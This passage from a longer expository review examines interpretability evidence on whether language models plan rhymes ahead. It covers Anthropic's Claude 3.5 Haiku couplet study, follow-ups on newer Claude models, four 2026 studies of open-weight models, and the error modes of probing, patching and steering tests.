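A finding passes this test, and so shows at least look-ahead, only if the information concerns a later choice and changing that information changes the earlier words. In the article task, the later choice is only one word away. Rhyming couplets allow the same test over a whole line of verse, where a model that has selected "rabbit" as the rhyme must produce several words that lead to it.

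## Choosing a rhyme in advance: the Claude 3.5 Haiku study

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, often represents possible rhyme words before it writes the line that ends in one of them. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues, traces how the model handles a range of tasks, including completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking its most likely token at every step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

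### Two accounts of the couplet

The last word of the line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. The model could choose that word when it reaches the end of the line, or before it starts writing.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find two parallel paths, one promoting words that fit the meaning and the other promoting words that rhyme, which would meet at the last word.

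The two accounts predict different activations at the line break, which the model processes as its own token before it writes any of the second line. At that point, an improvising model might represent the sound it has to match, but it would not need to represent particular end words. A planning model should represent words such as "rabbit" there, and changing those representations should change both the last word and the words that lead up to it.

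### A readable stand-in for one prompt

The researchers used the graph method of *Circuit Tracing* to see which activations contributed to "rabbit". Their *cross-layer* transcoder had 30 million features, each of which could contribute to its own layer and every later one.

The transcoder only approximates the perceptrons, so for each prompt the researchers added *error nodes* equal to the difference between the features' output and the real perceptrons' output. They also copied the attention patterns from the real model's run. With these additions, the stand-in reproduces the real model's activations on that prompt, though nobody can interpret the error nodes.

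The researchers then worked backward from the output "rabbit" to the features that had promoted it, removed those with little influence, and grouped the rest by meaning into a graph with a few labelled groups. They fixed the groups and labels before running any interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

An important part of the graph lay at the line break, where the researchers had not expected it. It ran as follows:

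- Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
- These activate features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
- The word features strengthen "say rabbit" features at "starving", the last token before the rhyme, and these promote the output "rabbit".

Other features promote words containing the "ab" sound of "grab".

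The mention of a carrot in the first line could explain why a feature for "rabbit" is active, but not why one for "habit" is, since "habit" has nothing to do with carrots but rhymes with "grab it". The links from the rhyme features to both words also suggest that the model is identifying possible endings.

Lindsey and colleagues often found important information stored on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. Similarly, the small tree-searching transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied stored partial paths on commas. Punctuation carries little meaning of its own, so a model may have room there for other information.

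The features at the line break could still have represented information that the model never uses. To rule that out, the researchers had to change the features in the real model.

### Changing the ending before the line starts

The researchers suppressed features at the line break by clamping them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger change than removing them. They also injected features for other words and other rhymes. Both interventions strongly affected the probabilities of the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit" and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The features at the line break therefore have a causal influence on the ending.

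To test whether a strong enough injection of "green" would produce the word wherever it was applied, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green" at one token after another, and measured how likely the model became to end the line with a different word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break, and did nothing even at the last token before the rhyme. This suggests that the model retrieves "green" from the line break when it completes the line, and that the feature doesn't directly promote "green" as the next word.

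Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that an effect at only one position would not be enough to show planning. If that position were the last token before the rhyme, the intervention might only be changing the model's choice of the next word, which is compatible with improvisation. The result supports planning because the intervention works at a position several words earlier.

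When the researchers change a feature, they hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which prevents indirect effects from developing before that layer. Effects on features in those early layers must therefore agree with the graph, so they provide no independent support for it. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output, and most of the evidence from the couplet is of this kind.

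### Do the words in between change?

So far, the evidence shows only forward planning. For backward planning, "rabbit" would also have to shape the words before it.

The researchers therefore computed a second graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It contained the same "rabbit" features at the line break. These activated features that usually come before phrases such as "like a", so the model seems to have chosen a comparison because it would lead naturally to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different transition that suited "habit". This answers the objection that the model writes what it would have written anyway and inserts the stored word at the end.

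The researchers also repeated the earlier interventions and had the model write the whole second line from scratch, sampling 500 lines for each intervention. The structure of the line changed to lead up to the new ending. If the model had prepared only the ending, we would expect the same opening words with a different last word, which would often fit awkwardly.

### Twenty-five more poems

To check whether this worked beyond one couplet, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about boxes of books that delight a reader, the model originally wrote about a bibliophile. With "green" injected, it described shelves of stories as "vibrant and green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote of pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

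The second of these lines shows backward planning particularly well, because the hopping and bouncing lead up to the rabbit. Other successes are less convincing. In a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads to the last word. The paper also counts an example ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit". The feature may represent the animal more than the word, or the researchers may have counted generously.

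The 70% measures how often the model follows an ending that the researchers planted, not how often it plans. When the researchers looked for features that the model had activated by itself, they found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, or that the model may sometimes improvise.

### Look-ahead, search or planning?

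The model's behavior on the couplet meets the definition of look-ahead, because the model represents a later word and that representation affects its choice of the words that come before.

Lindsey and colleagues go further and argue that the model considers several alternatives rather than simply predicting its own output. Their evidence is that "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and that suppressing one leads the model to use the other. This counts as search in the same modest sense as in Leela's chess network. The same reservation applies, since each candidate might promote its own ending separately, with no comparison until the model computes next-word probabilities.

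The experiments give little sign that the model evaluates candidate endings by their consequences, which planning in the full sense would require. When researchers inserted "green" into the model's activations as a candidate, the model wrote a line leading up to it, even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The model seems to use the rhyme to produce candidates but does not reliably reject one that breaks it. The study does not show that the model works out what kind of line each ending would give and prefers "rabbit" for that reason. When Anthropic's researchers call the behaviour planning, they mean that the model picks a goal in advance and writes towards it.

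### What the graph leaves out

The researchers say their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present the poem as an existence proof that this mechanism operates in particular cases, and they say their choice of cases is biased by what their tools can reveal. Working out a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours, which limits how many poems anyone can examine this way.

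Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. The error nodes may hide important steps, and the researchers discard weak links and simplify further when they group features by hand. The graph is also built with the attention patterns held fixed, so it cannot show how the model attends back to the line break when it writes "like" or the rhyme.

The interventions in the real model make up for many of these gaps, since they would have failed if the graph had been badly wrong about the line break. However, Jacopin notes that the paper does not say how strongly the researchers steered in the test that varied the position. In his own experiments, the best strength differed 25-fold between setups. Without knowing the strength, it is hard to tell how far the altered activations were from anything the model would normally compute.

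### The same couplet in newer Claude models

Anthropic has since looked for planned rhymes in newer models with two other methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the carrot couplet again to study Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into the activation. The two copies are trained together, so the description has to contain enough information to approximately reconstruct the activation.

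The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times and also "habit". On its own, this is weaker evidence than a simple probe would provide, because the describing network is itself a large language model and, as the researchers acknowledge, could infer things that the activation does not encode. For example, it could presumably guess a rabbit from a carrot. Its descriptions also contain invented details, including lines of verse that appear nowhere in the prompt.

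The researchers therefore edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. They converted the original and the edited description back into activations and took the difference, Δ. Then they added it to the model's activations h at the line break:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, so α sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. From α = 0.5 upwards, the model never ended the line in "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One such line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Opus 4.6's choice of ending therefore depends on information at the line break, as the older model's does.

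The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its ending. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their method may rebuild it imperfectly. The experiment also provides little evidence about backward planning, because the opening "His hunger was like a" stays the same in the line they show.

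An example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence on that point. It appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The method there, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the last layer's activations, at the same token and all later ones:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over tokens t, later tokens t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

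Here h_ℓ,t denotes the activations at layer ℓ and token t. From J_ℓ, the researchers derive one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to write its token now or later. They can then see which words the activations at any point tend to make more likely, and swap one word's direction for another's.

Given "The soldier marched into the night,", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" at every token, the ending became "morning light". The new last word is not surprising, since the direction for "light" promotes that word by design and was applied at every token. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative because it shows that an earlier word changed to fit the new ending. But this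 is a single couplet, and a swap at every token cannot show where the model stores the plan.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same work, also describes an experiment in which the researchers removed the most active of these word directions throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from passages about as well as before, but its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller, intact model. Rhyming therefore depends on representations of this kind. The experiment does not show that losing a planned end word caused the decline, because the removal also nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning.

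These results extend the finding from one Claude model to three, though the evidence from the newer two consists of one couplet each and a broad ablation. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying models whose weights nobody outside the company can inspect. Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four small open models and did not find it at the line break.

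## Whether other language models plan their rhymes

Four studies from 2026 looked for planned rhymes in *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found planning in all 23 models it examined. Another studied models of similar size and found little planning beyond the next few words. A third found that the line break controls the rhyme in one of 14 models, and the fourth found no such effect in its four models.

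### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

For *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) wanted a test simple enough to run on many models. They used 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion weights (written 1B to 32B). Most came in both a *base* version, trained only to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow requests.

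Instead of transcoder features, the researchers used differences between averages. They sorted words into ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and had a Claude model write 105 first lines for each. From 85 of these they computed steering directions. The direction that replaces an "-ing" rhyme with an "-ight" rhyme, for example, is

s = 1.5 · (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

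Both averages come from the same layer and the same token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The researchers added s at that layer and token while the model read a new "-ing" line, then let it write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and token where steering worked best. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

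They measured forward planning by the share of second lines that ended in the rhyme family they steered towards. In most models, this was about as high as the share of ordinary couplets that rhymed. It was much lower only in the models that were weakest at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

This measure cannot distinguish planning from improvisation, because in most models steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. An improvising model also has to use that word to choose a rhyme at the end of the second line, so if steering makes the word's activations indicate "-ight", the model will improvise an "-ight" rhyme.

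The case for planning therefore depends on the second measure, *regeneration*. The researchers took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the whole first line, and had the model supply the last word again. The model could no longer see the rhyme word, "brick". If it still chose a word from the same rhyme family more often than it would by chance, the remaining words must have made such an ending more likely. To estimate chance, they measured how often words from the other rhyme families appeared.

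All 23 models beat chance. The lines they wrote under steering led to the new rhyme family about as often as their ordinary lines led to the original one, so steering changed how the models composed the line as well as how they ended it.

The measure does not show how early the composition changed. In the example above, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, so a model that chose its ending only a few words ahead would pass. Subject matter could also help a model pass, because lines that end in "light", "night" or "bright" are often about light and darkness, and a direction computed from them may carry that theme along with the sound.

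To see how early steering takes effect, Maar and colleagues compared each model's predictions with and without it at every token of the second line. They counted the tokens where the most probable continuation differed, and those where

Σ p · log(p/q) > 1

Here p is the probability of each possible next token without steering, and q is its probability with steering. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if p and q are the same for every token. Both counts tended to be higher in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The point in the line where the first difference appeared varied much less with model size.

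The method also worked on questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". When the researchers steered from one answer to the other at the end of the question, the shares of "a" and "an" shifted as expected in all 23 models. But when the question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the new noun far less often than a question about the new noun would.

Another example helps to rule out the possibility that steering changes only the grammar. Gemma3 27B was told that 4 of 7 keys were lost and had to continue "Now there". Steering towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number it was going to give. Steering worked unusually well on this prompt. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "1"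 in only 9% of cases.

### An article that fits the coming noun

Hanna and Ameisen studied five instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 14B parameters. Their clearest evidence of planning comes from the choice between "a" and "an" described earlier, in which features for "accountant" lead the model to write "an".

A comparison of five models of different sizes shows that the hard part of this procedure to learn is choosing "an" where it is right. The researchers compiled 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". All five models were good at choosing "a" where it was right. The two smallest always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them.

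The smaller models could often work out the right word but did not use it to choose the word before it. Given the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun in more than 80% of cases, and even the smallest did moderately well. In a similar task that required choosing between "is" and "are", small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb.

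The 4B and 8B models seem to have part of the mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer features for the coming noun were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14B model had many such features active in both cases.

The ability does not extend to every task of this kind. When choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", Qwen3 models rarely had features for the coming noun active, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen also tested ten Chinese sentences that needed a *measure word*, a counting word that depends on the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Swapping the features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word to match in at most 52% of cases. They conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with tasks that are common and matter most for predicting text.

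### Rhymes that Qwen3 seems to improvise

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14B model rhymed in about 60% of cases, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The graphs of its successful couplets show that the model comes close to improvising. It begins the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending activate and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads copy information about how the first line's ending sounds, and this information promotes a rhyming word.

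The researchers tested this account by changing the features that mark an approaching line end. Boosting them early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words too soon. Suppressing them cut the rhyming rate below 20% on couplets that these models had completed with a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen also steered the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, which is good evidence that the features at the end of the first line determine the rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than they would from random sampling alone.

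To test whether the words written under steering made the new rhyme easier to reach, the researchers deleted the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, kept the couplet's first line, and had the model finish each version. With steering on, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either version, so the words written under steering gave no advantage. With steering off, the model still returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases after the steered words. It did so almost every time after the original words, but this comparison is biased because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model rhymed correctly.

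Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models plan rhymes forward but not backward. Maar and colleagues reported backward planning in Qwen3 models, but they used a different test. They removed the first line and checked whether the second line's words favoured the intended rhyme more than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could still read the original rhyme from it, and checked whether the new words suited the new rhyme better than the old words did. A second line that leaned only slightly towards its rhyme could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' test but not Hanna and Ameisen's.

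The interventions also differed. Hanna and Ameisen found rhyme features with an automatic rule that they say missed a fair number of them, so their steering may have left some information about the original rhyme in the model. The averages that Maar and colleagues used do not depend on finding individual features.

Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also boosted such features while models continued simple children's stories. In one story, this changed the continuation of a sentence about a girl seeing a cat from "and started to follow it" to "in the night". Larger models more often adapted the words before the target word, but even at 14B, only about 10% of the continuations contained the target word, made sense and led up to it. Such preparation would also raise Maar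 and colleagues' regeneration scores, so the two teams' results are compatible if Qwen3 usually prepares only the last few words of a line.

### A handoff at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* covers a larger range of sizes, with 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families that have between 0.6B and 70B parameters. It examines at which token a model stores the information that determines its rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, that token was the line break.

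The first experiments used probes to predict the rhyming word a model will write. Probes at the line break did better than probes at the first token of the second line, and the advantage tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models. The probe results suggest that all three families come to represent the rhyme at the line break as they get larger.

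To test whether the models use this information, the researchers patched activations between prompts with similar meanings but different rhymes. One prompt's line ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other's in "a sudden sense of fear". They moved activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". They did this for five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples from each.

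Patching the line break in every layer at once changed the rhyme in 67% of Gemma-3-27B's couplets, but in at most 7% for any of the other 13 models. Patching the last word of the first line changed it in 76% of cases in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B, so these two models encode the rhyme at the line break but still take it from the last word.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers but stops working around layer 30. At about the same point, patching the line break starts to work, reaching 63% at layer 33. The researchers call this change a *handoff* and confirmed it by steering with differences of averages, as Maar and colleagues had done. Steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

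The researchers then identified five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that move information from the last word to the line break. Three of them attend almost exclusively to the last word. Patching one head at a time had no effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of cases.

In a more specific test, the researchers changed only the last word, recorded how these heads responded at the line break, and inserted those responses into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme then appeared in 57% of cases, about 90% of the 63% they had achieved by replacing all the activations at the line break in the best layer. Doing the same with sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because the test used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%.

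The experiments confirm that Gemma 3 27B is the only one of these 14 models whose rhyme clearly depends on the line break. Other open models may also work this way. The researchers did not test Gemma 2, and Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the line break works well in both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues also identified two later heads that read from the last word of the first line and the line break while the model writes the second line. In each of four couplets, they picked a point where steering changed the next word and gave these two heads the activations they would have had under steering. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference between the two continuations. In one couplet, however, the model still preferred its original continuation.

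The handoff also doesn't show what the model stores at the line break. A head that copies the sound of "fright" to the next token may pass on the rhyme sound without choosing a word that fits it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found features for particular candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues tested for something similar by steering at the line break towards either of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". On their test line, this changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The larger model may therefore represent specific endings there, but they report only this one example.

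### Repeating the Haiku intervention on small models

In September 2026, Jacopin repeated the Haiku experiment that varied the position of the intervention, to see whether the result held in four base models: Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. He tested seven combinations of model, publicly available cross-layer transcoder and rhyme.

He had no tool for tracing a graph back from a finished couplet with these transcoders, so he searched for features whose output promotes words with a given rhyme. This method tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately, and it could miss features that represent a word for later use.

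In the first experiment, the model had to supply only the last word of a poem. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected one for a different rhyme, one token at a time, at eight strengths. In each of the seven combinations, the intervention had an effect at only one position, which was never a line break. That position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. The intervention raised the probability of the injected word to 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B, but to less than 1% in the other five combinations.

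An effect at the last token is compatible with improvisation. Randomly chosen features also had most of their influence there, though their influence was far weaker in the two successful combinations. The features Jacopin tried to suppress were not active at the last token, so unlike the Haiku researchers, he was not removing a planned word.

A model with one word left to write has little to plan, so he next ended the prompt at a line break and let the model write the whole line. This gave 8,640 lines from four combinations. When he injected "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with that word. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out.", which still ends in the poem's rhyme. The injection changed how the lines began, but its effect did not last to the end.

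The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines ended in "around" itself. Without them, the number rose from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin also reports stricter counts, in which steering seems to remove such endings. These counts add little because they exclude lines where "around" appears earlier, which is nearly every line written under steering.

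His last experiment did not use transcoders. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and patched all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other. The fourth line that Gemma 2 2B then wrote ended in the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that was not statistically significant. The activations at the line break did differ between the poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but changing them had little effect on the rhyme.

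Jacopin ran this test on one model that often fails to rhyme. Without patching, the model matched the poem's own rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 lines. The test would still have detected a change of rhyme in as few as 1.4% of lines, so a strong effect like the one in Haiku is very unlikely. The test does not show whether the model plans from information at the last word of the third line, because Jacopin did not change that information. Maar and colleagues found that steering at that position works in small models.

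### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Models | What counted as planning | Where the researchers looked | Causal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steering changes the rhyme, and the words of the line favour it | Last word of the first line and line break | Yes, steering | Planning in all models, mostly controlled from the last word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen3 models, 0.6B–14B | A representation of a later word produces it and shapes the words before it | Word before an article; end of the first line | Yes, changing features | Planning for the next word in larger models, little over a whole line |
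| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Replacing activations at a token changes the rhyme | Last word of the first line and line break | Yes, patching, after probes | Line break controls the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | 4 base models, 0.6B–2.6B | Changing the line break alters the rhyme at the end of the next line | Line break and all other tokens | Yes, steering and patching | No effect of the line break on the rhyme |

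All four studies intervened on the models rather than relying on probes alone, and much of their conflict comes from where in the text they looked. They largely agree that the line break has a strong influence on the rhyme in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and little or none in the other open models they tested there. They disagree about whether models that read the rhyme from the last word of the first line are planning. Maar and colleagues say they are, because the second line's words favour its ending. Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter test to Qwen3 and find that the words hardly prepare for a new rhyme.

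Jacopin also repeated Maar and colleagues' steering experiment on three of their models. Steering cut the rhyming rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. He calls this an exact replication, but he steered at a fixed layer about four fifths of the way through each network, whereas the published method selects the best layer for each model. Steering on the last word works best in the early layers, so his rerun is a weak test of their result. He rightly notes that the models are hard to compare, because the length of the steering direction varied from 4 in Llama 1B to 116 in Gemma 2B.

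Poor transcoders are unlikely to explain why the line break has so little effect in these models. Jacopin's steering did depend heavily on the transcoders, and the increase in the injected word's probability ranged from about fourfold to ten-millionfold across his combinations, so a badly chosen transcoder could hide a plan. But patching does not use transcoders, and it also showed no effect at the line break in Gemma 2 2B. *Where's the Plan?* found the same by patching 13 of its 14 models. Poor transcoders could still explain why Hanna and Ameisen found few features for particular end words in Qwen3.

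### Does planning grow with scale?

Within a model family, several signs of planning become stronger as models get larger. Qwen3 models get better at choosing "an", probes at the line break become more accurate, and steering changes more of the words in a line. Jacopin found no such trend between his two Qwen3 models, but neither responded strongly enough to support much of a conclusion about scale.

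Larger models are also better at rhyming, so part of the apparent growth in planning in couplets may reflect better rhyming. All of Maar and colleagues' measures correlate with how often a model rhymes. When they restricted the comparison to cases where models rhymed reliably, the measures began to diverge, and models whose predictions changed earlier in the line did not necessarily rhyme better.

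Size alone cannot explain which models use the line break. Gemma2 9B does, but Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Other differences between the models must matter, perhaps in their training data or design, but the four studies don't identify them. Gemma splits a comma and the following line break into two tokens, where Qwen and Llama use one. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also do this and show no handoff, so the split alone is not enough to produce one. Jacopin suggests that planning at the line break may start somewhere between 2.6B and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has not published. The Gemma results fit such a threshold within a family, but not one that applies to all models.

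Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn and brings little benefit. During ordinary training, a model always receives the correct preceding text. Even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", it is given "an" when it learns to predict the noun, so it does not have to continue from its own mistake. Training on text that the model writes itself, as in reinforcement learning, would make it continue from such mistakes.

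Comparing base and instruction-tuned models is the nearest available test of whether learning from its own output makes a model plan more. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in the tuned versions, though these also rhyme better. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, the tuned Qwen3 models were better at choosing between "is" and "are", while the base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so neither result isolates the effect of learning from a model's own output.

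## Detecting planning from the inside: tests and their errors

The rhyme studies reached different conclusions about similar models partly because they used different tests. Like a medical test, a test for planning can be positive when there is no plan or negative when there is one. Doctors measure how often these errors happen by trying a test on patients whose condition they already know. Researchers have hardly any networks for which they already know the answer. They know nearly the whole procedure of the small transformer that climbs trees, and they know that a network with random weights has learned no plans. They have no such answer for Leela or a large language model, so they have to reason about what else could have produced each result.

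The table does this for seven tests, with one case from the earlier sections for each.

| Test | What a positive result establishes | Cause of a false positive | Cause of a false negative | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | The system does well where foresight would help | A large stock of rules covers the same situations | The network finds the right move but plays another | Leela's forgotten puzzles |
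| Extra thinking time | More computation improves the choice | A simple rule needs several updates to spread over the board | The network finishes its plan early or cannot use the time | A one-layer Sokoban agent had plans that researchers could read and steer, but waiting helped it solve only 0.8% more levels |
| Probe | The activations contain information about a future step | The probe works out the step itself, or the network ignores the information | The probe looks in the wrong place or for the wrong thing | Llama-3.1-70B encodes the rhyme at the line break but takes it from the word before |
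| Patching | The output depends on whatever differs between two inputs at that place | The inputs differ in more than the plan | Both inputs lead to the same plan, or the network keeps a copy elsewhere | In Gemma-3-27B, patching single heads did nothing, but patching five together changed the rhyme |
| Steering | A push in a chosen direction changes what follows | The push disrupts the network in general, or promotes a word directly | The direction, strength or layer is wrong | Random directions sent a Sokoban agent down the long route in about 30% of levels |
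| Features and graphs | A labelled concept helps to produce the output | The label is wrong, or the stand-in differs from the real network | The dictionary has no feature for the plan | Researchers found planned words in only about half of the Haiku poems they investigated |
| Reading the weights | How the network builds and uses a plan, on any input | A tidy account fits the average weights but not the exceptions | The procedure is too spread out to recognise | Most of the Sokoban agent's individual kernels lack the clean pattern that their average shows |

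Combining tests helps when their weaknesses differ, as with probing and patching on Leela, but helps less when one flaw can produce both results. In a steering study, for example, an injected word can raise the count of successful lines just by appearing in them, so Jacopin recommends recounting without the lines that contain it.

### Is it the network or the probe?

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn the answers without relying much on what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and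 memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A simpler linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's score on the real tags is much better evidence about ELMo, because that probe was much less able to fit random tags. Simple probes can memorise too. A bilinear probe, the type that Jenner and colleagues later trained on Leela, scored 89.0% at finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, and 82.4% on the matching control.

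A random-network baseline keeps the true labels but randomises the network's weights. It measures how much a probe can extract from a network that has learned nothing, which Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* can be a significant amount. The Leela probe receives the first move's target square, so it could succeed by learning which squares usually follow which. A probe on the copy with random weights could learn the same patterns, but it did far worse, so these patterns cannot explain the probe's success on the trained network.

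Control tasks are harder to design for plans than for words. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words because they measure whether a probe memorises words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unrealistic even for words, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. A better control randomises labels only among cases that share an obvious cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the activation comes, so a probe might detect only its position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did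 better on the real labels than the shuffled ones.

One could test rhymes in the same way, by shuffling the final words among couplets whose first lines end in the same sound. If a probe at the line break beat this control, it would have found information about a particular word, not just about the sound that word has to match.

Neither kind of control shows whether the network uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where one property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

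### The second input decides what patching can find

Patching transfers everything that differs between two runs at the chosen place, so the result is hard to interpret if the inputs differ too much. For example, if an experimenter patches the activations at the last token of one poem into an unrelated poem and the rhyme changes, the model may simply have received the first poem's whole context. Jacopin avoided this by using pairs of poems that differed in one word.

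He also checked that the procedure did not itself change the rhymes. When the changed word kept the same rhyme, the number of lines that rhymed with the poem fell from 136 to 114 out of 420, a difference that could be due to chance. Patching at a position before the changed word should have no effect, because the two runs are identical there. An earlier version of his program failed this check, which exposed a bug.

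The more similar the two inputs are, the fewer kinds of plan patching can detect. Jacopin's pairs can reveal a plan that depends on the last word of the third line. But if the model had already planned a fourth line about a lost key, whatever the rhyme, both runs would contain that plan and patching would not detect it. A null result is therefore evidence only against plans that would differ between the two inputs.

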